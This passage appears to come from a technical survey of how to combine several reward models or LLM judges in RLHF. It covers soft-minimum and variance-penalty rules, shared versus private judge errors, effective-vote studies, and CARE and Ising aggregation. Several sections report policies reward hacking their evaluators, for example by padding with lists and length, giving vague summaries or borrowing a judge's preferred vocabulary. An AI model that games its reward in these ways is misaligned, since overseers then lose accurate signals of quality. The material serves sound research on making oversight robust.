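With scores of 1, 2 and 6, equal default weights and τ = 1, the three exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.002. Their average is 0.169, and minus the logarithm of that is 1.78, which lies between the minimum score of 1 and the mean of 3. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives weights of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. The average score under these weights is 1.29, and the remaining 0.49 of the 1.78 is the penalty for departing from equal weights.

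When τ is very large, exp(−r_i/τ) is close to 1 − r_i/τ. Z is then close to 1 − (Σ u_i·r_i)/τ, and −τ·log Z approaches the ordinary weighted mean. For small τ, let m be the lowest score and take it out of the sum:

soft minimum = m − τ·log Σ u_i·exp(−(r_i − m)/τ).

The remaining sum is at most 1 and at least the default weight of the lowest-scoring evaluator. With three equally weighted evaluators, the soft minimum therefore exceeds the lowest score by at most τ·log 3, or about 1.1τ, and this gap shrinks to zero as τ does. The table shows the change for the scores 1, 2 and 6.

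| τ | Soft minimum | Weights on 1, 2 and 6 | Mean − variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | −20.33 |
| 1 | 1.78 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.005 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2.36 | 0.52, 0.38, 0.10 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.24 | 2.77 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.32 | 2.98 |

The last column comes from *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), which derives the soft minimum from an adversary that picks a pessimistic distribution of rewards and incurs a KL penalty for it. If the rewards are normally distributed, the soft minimum is exactly the mean minus variance/(2τ), so the disagreement penalty with λ = 1/(2τ) approximates it. The approximation works well at high temperatures, but at low ones it can fall below the lowest score, which no non-negative weighting of the evaluators can do.

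Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because one very low score can dominate the exact formula when τ is small. But the approximation depends on an estimate of the variance, which they say has a relative error of about 71% with five reward models.

They also show that pessimism is a choice, because a standard Bayesian treatment of the same uncertainty leads to a soft maximum, τ·log Σ u_i·exp(r_i/τ), which raises the score of answers that evaluators disagree about. For scores of 1, 2 and 6 at τ = 1, it gives 4.93. The argument for pessimism is that optimization selects for overrated answers, so disagreement about an optimized answer is more likely than usual to come from a score that is too high.

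The weights also determine how much a policy gains by improving each score. *C-MORAL*, a 2026 paper on training language models to design molecules that meet several targets at once, gives the slope of the soft minimum with respect to evaluator j's score as w*_j, so a small increase in that score raises the soft minimum by w*_j times as much. At τ = 1, almost all the possible gain in the example comes from raising the scores of 1 and 2. *C-MORAL* contrasts this with the geometric mean, the N-th root of the product of the scores, whose slopes here would be 0.76, 0.38 and 0.13. The geometric mean also rewards raising the lowest score most, but it rewards raising the highest score more than the soft minimum does.

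Because the slopes are never negative, raising any evaluator's score never lowers the soft minimum. The formula also limits how much one evaluator can raise it. With the earlier five evaluators and τ = 1, the soft minimum is 5.22 whether the fifth gives 15 or a million. But one evaluator can lower it without limit, and a score of −5 from the fifth brings it down to −3.39.

The temperature has the same units as the scores, so a sensible value depends on their scale. For scores between 0 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives a result within 0.125 of the mean, which may be too close to offer much protection.

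In this rule, a high weight means only that an evaluator gave the answer a low score, not that the evaluator has been accurate. The default weights u can include evidence of accuracy. If the weights carry over from one training step to the next, the minimization becomes a game between the weights and the policy.

### Five reward models that differ only in their seed

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of these rules for language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. In half of the experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of these labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

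The five reward models, which usually had 44 million parameters each, shared the same training data and settings. They differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. The experiments compared optimizing against the ensemble's mean, its minimum, and its mean minus a variance penalty with the average result of optimizing against each reward model alone.

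The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500. All three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) improved the final gold score by as much as 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization with either set of labels. The plain mean overoptimized with noisy labels, though the damage was still small at the largest n. Answers chosen by the mean beat those chosen by single reward models 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty.

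Every rule worked less well under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without a noticeable loss in quality. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

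The choice of rule also mattered more in reinforcement learning. The table gives, for noisy labels, the share of prompts on which each rule beat the single reward models according to the gold model.

| Reward model size | Procedure | Mean | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 1.3 billion | best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
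| 1.3 billion | reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

With the smallest reward models, a policy trained on the mean did about as well as one trained on a single evaluator. During training with noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was moving toward answers that some reward models rated much higher than others did, which may explain why it did about as well as the single-evaluator policy.

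Coste and colleagues also found that validation loss did not predict which reward models would fail when used alone. The one with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimization, while some with lower losses did, so a developer could not have avoided the problem by picking the model with the lowest loss. Ensembles of four or five reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, with little difference between four and five.

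The noisy-label results probably overstate how well these rules work. Random flips have no pattern, so reward models with different seeds can fit them differently, and their scores then differ where they are wrong. Human mistakes often follow a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers, which five models trained on the same labels would all learn. In experiments with human preference data, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum performed worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. Afrin and Shihab interpret the results of Coste and colleagues as showing that conservative rules help most when labels are noisy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still uses the worst-case rule, taking the minimum over an ensemble when training directly on preference pairs.

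### Judges that rarely object

The best rule depends on which way the evaluators err. If they sometimes overrate an answer but never underrate it, no score is below the true quality, so the minimum is at least as close to it as any other score or average. If they err equally in both directions, the minimum is too low on average and noisier than the mean.

LLM judges can lean heavily toward approval. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (the true-positive rate) but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback (the true-negative rate). Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the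 largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

With yes-or-no verdicts, taking the minimum gives every judge a veto, and taking the median amounts to a majority vote. Jain and colleagues tried thresholds in between and found that rejecting feedback when at least 4 of the 14 judges called it invalid worked best. This *minority veto* caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

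Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The majority vote was off by up to 14.8 percentage points, partly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable. After they repaired most of these, the largest error was 4.8 points for the majority vote and 2.8 for the minority veto. Missing verdicts hardly affected the veto, because it counts only objections. The comparison somewhat favors the veto, since they chose its threshold using the human labels. The veto's largest error was 4.4 points on models not used to choose the threshold, without the repairs.

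A rough calculation shows why so few objections should be enough. Suppose each judge objects to 25% of invalid feedback and 4% of valid feedback. An objection is then about six times as likely when the feedback is invalid, while an approval is only 1.3 times as likely when the feedback is valid. If the judges err independently, one objection counts as much as seven approvals. With 7.5% of the feedback invalid, a piece of feedback is probably invalid once three of the 14 judges object, which is close to the four that Jain and colleagues found.

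Their judges did not err independently, and that limits what any veto can do.

| Objections needed to reject | Invalid caught, if independent | Invalid caught, observed | Valid rejected, if independent | Valid rejected, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | about 74% | 44% | up to 42% |
| 4 | 48% | 30.9% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| 7 (majority vote) | 4% | 19.2% | almost none | not reported |

All 14 judges missed the same 26% or so of the invalid feedback, so even a one-vote veto would have let it through. That veto would also have rejected a large share of the valid feedback. The judges unanimously approved only about 58% of it, although some of the rest drew no objection and was only missing a verdict.

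With enough human labels, a developer can correct for the judges' leniency directly. If a share g of a model's feedback is valid, a judge should approve a share

g × (true-positive rate) + (1 − g) × (1 − true-negative rate).

Jain and colleagues estimated the two rates for each judge from labeled feedback and solved for g. With labels for five of the six models, the largest error on the sixth was 1.2 points. The method corrects a model's average but does not identify which pieces of feedback are invalid, so it cannot replace an aggregation rule when the scores are used for training.

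### What a veto costs

A rule near the minimum gives every judge the power to reject a good answer, so each added judge brings another chance of a wrong rejection. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026), panels of one to six models reviewed 492 database queries and accepted a query only if every judge approved it. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries, but also fewer correct ones.

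*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for panels of three judges that decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or conflicts. When a single vote for "conflicting" could block a verdict, the panel caught 89.3% of the conflicting cases, but its accuracy on the other cases was 67.0%, compared with 78.0% for direct judging.

A harsh score can also come from a failure to read the judge's output. Acharya and colleagues describe software that records a zero whenever this happens. On one benchmark, it couldn't read 3.4% of outputs on average, and 33% of the smallest judge's. If three judges each fail independently 3.4% of the time, the minimum will be zero for about one answer in ten, whatever its quality. A developer who uses the minimum therefore needs to treat unreadable outputs as missing. In reinforcement learning, a judge that consistently scores one kind of good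 answer too low does more lasting damage than these failures, because the policy learns to avoid that kind of answer.

Some panels already lean toward rejection. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven judges voted on 3,241 programs, and the panel erred mostly by rejecting correct ones. One program used a short, correct formula to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. It passed every test, but four of the seven judges voted against it, one because of its own faulty derivation. When the vote was 4 to 3, the majority was right only 62.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% overall. A minority veto would make this panel's main error more common. A developer can't tell from the votes alone which way a panel leans, and so needs some labeled examples before moving the rule toward the minimum.

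## Errors that all the evaluators share

If every evaluator overrates an answer by three points, the combined score also rises by three points under the mean, the median, the minimum, the soft minimum and the variance penalty. The choice between these rules therefore matters only for mistakes that some evaluators make and others don't.

To keep these apart, write evaluator j's error on an answer as

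e_j = c + u_j,

where c is the *shared error*, the same for every evaluator, and u_j is evaluator j's *private error*. If all the judges on a panel favor long answers, that preference belongs to c. If one judge favors answers written by its own model family, that belongs to its u_j. When the shared and private errors are independent of one another and the private errors have equal variance, the average of J evaluators has error variance

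Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

This is the earlier variance formula rewritten. Averaging can reduce Var(u) = (1 − ρ)σ² but not Var(c) = ρσ².

### What disagreement measures

Developers often treat disagreement between evaluators as a warning and agreement as reassurance. Define the disagreement on an answer as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Evaluator j's score is q + c + u_j, and the mean score is q + c plus the average private error. Subtracting one from the other cancels the quality and the shared error, so only private errors remain. Afrin and Shihab give the expected value as

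expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u).

Here are two panels of four evaluators, each evaluator having an error variance of 1:

| Panel | Shared variance | Private variance | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| Mostly private errors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.325 |

The panel with mostly shared errors disagrees a ninth as much as the other panel, but its average has almost three times the error variance, so a developer who picked the panel with less disagreement would get the less accurate average.

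Evaluators can also disagree for harmless reasons, such as one of them being equally harsh on every answer to a prompt. Low disagreement shows only that the errors the evaluators don't share are small.

### Two worlds with the same scores

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores can detect the evaluators' shared error without outside evidence or extra assumptions. The table shows three evaluators' scores for two short answers and two long ones, with two explanations of how the scores came about.

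| Answer | Scores | Quality in world 1 | Errors in world 1 | Quality in world 2 | Errors in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | 6, 4, 5 | 5 | +1, −1, 0 | 8 | −2, −4, −3 |
| B (short) | 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 0, +1, −1 | 7 | −3, −2, −4 |
| C (long) | 7, 8, 9 | 8 | −1, 0, +1 | 5 | +2, +3, +4 |
| D (long) | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0, 0, 0 | 4 | +3, +3, +3 |

In world 1, the long answers are better, and each evaluator makes small mistakes that the others don't share. In world 2, the short answers are better, but all three evaluators underrate them by about three points and overrate the long ones by about as much. The average picks C in both worlds, although C is the best answer in world 1 and only the third best in world 2. The evaluators agree perfectly about D, which is the worst of the four answers in world 2.

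The general proof takes one line. Let h be any function of the prompt and the answer that averages zero over the answers. Replace the quality q by q + h, and every error e_j by e_j − h. The scores become

(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j,

which is what they were before. In the table, h is +3 for the short answers and −3 for the long ones. Requiring h to average zero just keeps each evaluator's errors centered on zero.

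The two worlds produce identical scores, so anything a developer computes from the scores is also identical, including their correlations, their disagreement and the weights an algorithm learns from them. This remains true with more answers or more evaluators. An algorithm that recovers the true quality in world 1 must therefore get it wrong in world 2.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Experiments can measure how much error evaluators share in practice by using tasks whose correct answers come from another source. Guneet Kohli ran one in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible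 of two explanations. A hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct. A fourth test used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is better than the other.

The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 is the reason to expect much from nine judges. If voters err independently and each is right more often than not, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question becomes almost certain to be correct as the number of voters grows. To find out how well the nine judges would have done if their errors were independent, Kohli estimated how often each judge gives each label to items of each true class, separately for items on which people agreed a lot, somewhat or little. Kohli then simulated judges with the same error rates voting independently.

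| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Nine independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three classification datasets, the panel scored 22.0, 14.0 and 7.6 points below what independent voting would give. It barely beat its best judge on MNLI and lost to it on every other dataset. Choosing the best judge after seeing the results slightly inflates its score, but probably not by as much as its 6.5-point lead over the panel on SNLI.

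Part of the correlation could arise because some items are hard for every evaluator. The simulation already accounts for that, and difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. Dividing difficulty more finely, into ten levels, raised this to 13.5%.

Shared errors are easiest to see in unanimous votes. On MNLI, the nine judges all gave the same answer to 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. All nine were also wrong on another 22 items, but they didn't all choose the same wrong label. On the items that all nine missed, "contradiction" made up 51% of the wrong labels, though it was the correct label for only 16.5% of the dataset.

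Using judges from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Errors had an average correlation of 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and sampling with more randomness all left that number near 2.2. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, because the errors became more alike.

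Kohli then tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes. *Dawid–Skene*, a method from 1979, assumes that the judges err independently and estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without correct labels. It did worse than a majority vote on MNLI, but on AlphaNLI it closed 10.5% of the gap to independent voting, the best result of any stable method. Weighting each judge by its accuracy, measured on separate labeled items, gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other datasets. Weights based on the correlations between errors closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

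### How far the panel result reaches

All four tests ask for a choice among two or three labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether judges grading essays or code on a scale would share more or fewer of their errors. The human majority is a debatable standard on items where people split, but the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. Samples of ten human labels per item provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, so the items allow more independence than the models showed.

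*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) expands the panel to 32 models on the same three classification datasets and finds 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. It also compares the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it, rather than reducing each item to one correct label, and calculates how many randomly drawn people would match the human distribution as well as the judges do. By this measure, the 32 models are worth between 2.3 and 3.75 people.

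Li and colleagues' results suggest a modest improvement in how to pick a panel. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with models ranked 15th or lower. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the measured variety of the judges' errors rose by 25% to 56%. The strong models they removed had largely duplicated one another. However, more varied errors don't guarantee a better average. They construct a panel of four equally accurate judges in which the errors become more varied but the squared error of the average rises by 25%.

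A developer seldom knows which judge is best, because finding out takes labeled data and the best judge on one dataset may not be the best on another. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy and the panel scored 72.0%, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by 4.5 points on average.

The case for panels goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which compared GPT-4 with a panel of three small models of the time, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel cost less than a seventh as much. On three sets of factual questions, the judges checked answers against a reference. The panel agreed with human graders more than any of its members did on two sets and came second on the third. These results are stronger than Kohli suggests in describing them as a comparison with the average judge. The panel beat its best member only narrowly,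 by 0.763 to 0.749 and 0.906 to 0.902 on a scale of agreement corrected for chance. GPT-4 did poorly partly because of its prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its agreement on one of the three sets from 0.627 to 0.725.

Verga and colleagues also give an example of a private error that a panel can reduce. On one set of harder questions, each judge scored its own answers more generously, relative to human graders, than any other judge did. The panel's three judges came from different model families, so the other two could outvote a judge grading its own answers. On another set, the panel's deviation from human accuracy scores varied less across the models it graded than GPT-3.5's did, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 6.1.

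A panel can protect against one judge's peculiarities and still fail when most judges make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an example from multiple-choice questions, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

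### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, whereas choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

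Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models had more similar errors, even after controlling for whether the models shared a developer. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement on errors, and a shared developer with 2.2 points more. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer mattered more than accuracy, at 6.6 points compared with 1.4.

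Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because good models agree a lot merely by being right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy will be both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. The standard correction is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

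so if the two models in fact match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability that each model assigns to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both of the benchmarks they used. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar errors, so difficulty doesn't account for the trend.

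A judge that would make a certain mistake itself tends to accept it from another model. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, most of all when the judge and the model come from the same developer. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged a small model from its own family to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. In training, the evaluators grade the policy, so if it resembles them, they are likely to miss many of its ordinary mistakes.

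A panel of stronger judges can be more accurate even if their errors are more correlated. Suppose a new generation of judges halves the error variance from 1 to 0.5, while the correlation between errors doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The shared variance stays at 0.3, and the private variance falls from 0.7 to 0.2. With four judges, the error variance of the average falls from 0.475 to 0.35. With a very large panel, it is about 0.3 for both generations, because the new judges reduce only the private variance, which averaging would have removed anyway.

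Both studies rely mostly on multiple-choice questions, can't establish why the errors converge, and cover models well behind the best current ones. Goel and colleagues warn that if the trend continues, it could undermine the benefit of using several models as a jury. The 32-judge study is more recent, but it measures how much error judges share at one time, not whether that amount is growing.

### Methods that model the dependence

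An algorithm can get past the identification limit by assuming that shared errors take a particular form. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a few hidden factors drive the judges' scores. One factor is quality, and the others are *confounders* such as length or style, which push many judges' scores in the same direction.

For numerical scores, the method has three steps:

1. **Invert the covariance matrix of the scores.** If the scores follow a bell curve, an entry of the inverse is zero when two judges' scores have no remaining connection after accounting for all the other judges.
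2. **Split the inverse into S − L.** The matrix S is mostly zeros, with a few entries for judges that are directly linked, such as two versions of one model. The matrix L is made up of a handful of patterns, each showing how strongly one hidden factor affects every judge.
3. **Pick the strongest pattern in L, call it quality, and weight the judges by it.** One variant also subtracts the other patterns, to remove confounders that overlap with quality.

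The last two steps rest on assumptions. Many different sets of factors could produce the same L. Zhao and colleagues get a unique answer by requiring the patterns to be at right angles to one another and to differ in strength, and they prove that small departures from right angles cause only limited error. They also assume that the strongest pattern represents quality. If the judges' scores depend more on length than on quality, the method will measure length instead. Where this assumption is in doubt, they suggest checking the chosen pattern against a small set of human ratings.

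A second version handles yes-or-no judgments and preferences. It looks for three groups of judges that err independently once the hidden factors are fixed. It then averages the products of three scores, one from each group. It can use these averages to recover how the judges typically score good and bad answers, with and without the confounder.

In tests with 11 to 20 small judges, the numerical version of CARE had the lowest error on all six scoring datasets. The headline figure of 26.8% less error comes from comparing it with majority voting on UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers. The plain average did much better than majority voting there, and CARE's error was about 9% lower than the average's. Across the six datasets, CARE's error was 17% lower than the plain average's. On six other datasets, which covered classification and preferences, the version for discrete judgments beat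 every older method on five, while the numerical version did worse than the plain average on three.

Zhao and colleagues also induced shared errors in the judges. Adding fake citations to an answer moved the plain average by 0.325 points on a ten-point scale and CARE's score by 0.233. In another test, they gave judges empty answers such as the single word "Solution". A majority of judges accepted "Solution" as correct in 55.8% of cases, and CARE accepted it in 37.1%. CARE reduced these errors, but a policy could still exploit them.

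*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a model from the physics of magnets to account for dependence between judges' yes-or-no votes. In a simple case, three judges are each right 70% of the time, and two of them are exact copies. The copies vote yes and the third judge votes no. A rule that assumes independence puts the chance that yes is correct at 70%. But the copies count as only one judge, so the evidence is one vote against one, and the chance is 50%.

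An *Ising model* handles partial copies. With J_j = 1 when judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise, it sets

P(votes | true label y) proportional to exp(Σ_j h_j·J_j + Σ_{j<k} W_jk·J_j·J_k).

The number h_j sets how readily judge j votes yes, and a positive W_jk makes judges j and k more likely to vote yes together. Both can depend on the true label y. Comparing the formula for y = 1 with the one for y = 0 gives the odds that the answer is good. If the W's are the same for both labels, the pair terms cancel and the best rule is a weighted vote, with weights that account for redundancy among the judges. If the W's differ, the best rule also depends on which judges voted yes together.

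Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring the dependence between judges can hurt accuracy no matter how many judges there are. In their starkest example, every judge votes yes half the time, whatever the true label is. When the label is yes, the judges tend to vote together, so the vote is nearly always lopsided in one direction or the other. When the label is no, they split about evenly. A rule that assumes the judges are independent can't use these votes to tell the labels apart, but a rule that checks whether the vote is lopsided makes almost no errors once the panel is large.

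On real data with six judges, the Ising model was more accurate than a weighted majority vote at deciding whether a passage answers a question (90% against 82%), detecting toxic comments (79% against 72%) and spotting faulty summaries (68% against 61%). The fitting procedure uses no labels and instead alternates between estimating them and updating the h's and W's. The theorems cover the ideal rule under the true model, not the rule this procedure finds. Like CARE, the procedure can fit another hidden cause of the votes in place of the true label.

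### Why the gains and the negative result can both hold

Gains of seven or eight points seem to contradict Kohli, who argues that no weighting can extract a third independent vote from judges worth about 2.2, and that methods like CARE face the same limit. But Kohli didn't run CARE or an Ising model, so the evidence doesn't fully support the general claim. The effective number describes an equally weighted average and doesn't limit every way of using the votes, as the example of the lopsided votes shows. On MNLI, at least one judge had the right label on 94.9% of items, so a better rule for combining the votes may be possible.

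Kohli's most damaging comparison is with the best single judge, which the main results for CARE and the Ising model don't include. CARE's judges ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In a panel that uneven, a method can gain a lot by shifting weight away from the weak judges, without removing any error that the strong ones share. CARE also uses outside evidence. Zhao and colleagues chose its settings by their performance on a held-out 15% of each dataset, a step the plain average doesn't need.

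The one direct test of CARE on selecting answers found no gain. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The plain mean picked a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems, CARE on 9.2%, and covariance weights and the minimum on 10.8% each. These differences are within the noise. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. Using all five judges was better than using one at a time, by 2.8 percentage points on average.

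Training could make CARE's main assumption harder to satisfy. At the start of a run, a model's answers may differ mostly in quality, and quality may well be the strongest factor behind the scores. If the answers later become similar in quality but still vary in length or style, one of these confounders can become the strongest factor. An algorithm that refits its weights at that point would reward the confounder.

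## Experiments that optimize against a fixed mixture

A panel that is accurate on a benchmark can still fail in training, because training changes the outputs that the panel scores. Developers usually test evaluators on outputs from existing models, but a policy under optimization moves toward outputs that score highly, which may be unlike any in the test. Researchers call this change in the evaluators' inputs *distribution shift*.

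Testing a judge before training can easily miss rare faults. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested its judges on 738 examples. If a judge badly overrates one ordinary output in 10,000, a test of that size has about a 7% chance of including any such output. Training can still lead a policy to exploit the fault in most of its answers.

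The same experiment shows that a judge's test score can be a poor guide to how well it works in training. Liu and colleagues treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some judges gave a score at once, and others reasoned first. This training greatly narrowed the gap between the two kinds in how well they agreed with gpt-oss-120b on the test examples. But policies trained against the judges that didn't reason got rising scores from those judges and falling scores from gpt-oss-120b, while policies trained against the reasoning judges got high scores from both. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a contrasting case, in which reasoning judges had a clear lead on validation tasks, but the lead shrank and often reversed once the judges were used to guide a policy.

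Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the errors of one judge, GPT-4o-mini, during training. Before training, it wrongly credited the model's answers on 10.3% of all medical rubric criteria, according to the majority of three stronger judges. Every 25 steps during training, the researchers checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to credit. The three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in the run and 65% later, although the judge and the rubrics stayed the same. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 10.3%, which covers all criteria. Accuracy before training did matter, since the share of new credits rejected stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge.

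How far the outputs shift from the starting policy depends on the optimization procedure. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.2 for 64 draws. In the reinforcement-learning runs of Wolf and colleagues, the gold score of a policy trained on a single reward model collapsed once the divergence passed 200. Best-of-n would need more than 10²² draws to reach even 50, so holding up against a search through 64 answers is a fairly mild test of a panel.

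A policy can also exploit an evaluator without moving far from its starting point, if the evaluator has a flaw nearby. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised one of a judge's pass rates from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

### Twenty-five reward models

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues used their 25 reward models per task and size to test whether mixtures hold up when optimized against. The models covered every combination of five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds, which let the researchers compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a *pretrain ensemble* come from five different pretraining runs, while those of a *finetune ensemble* share a single pretraining run. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant,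 and writing summaries faithful to a source document.

Disagreement about optimized outputs was greatest among models from different pretraining runs, probably because fine-tuning builds on what a model learned in pretraining. The pretraining seed changed each model's initial parameters and the sample of text it saw. But pretraining five models is expensive, and most later work on ensembles has varied only the fine-tuning.

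The extra variety helped. With the largest reward models (3 billion parameters), best-of-n summaries of Reddit posts beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time when a single reward model selected them, 87.3% when the mean of a finetune ensemble did, and 90% when the mean of a pretrain ensemble did. A larger T5 reward model, not used for selection, judged these comparisons.

In reinforcement learning, which was a harder test, the larger T5 model's score often fell while the training objective was still improving. This happened most with single reward models. It also happened in many cases with finetune ensembles, but with pretrain ensembles only when the members were of the smallest size. Because the larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM-2-Large, a language model not trained on those data, to compare outputs.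 It detected more reward hacking than the T5 evaluator.

They then inspected the outputs and found five habits that every member of the ensemble rewarded:

- **Lists.** About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred the reply or not. After training against the ensemble, the share was roughly 50%.
- **Length and copying.** Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. In the preference data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
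- **Brevity and vagueness.** Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that says less has fewer chances to be wrong. All the reward models favored this strategy, and ensembles helped little on this task.

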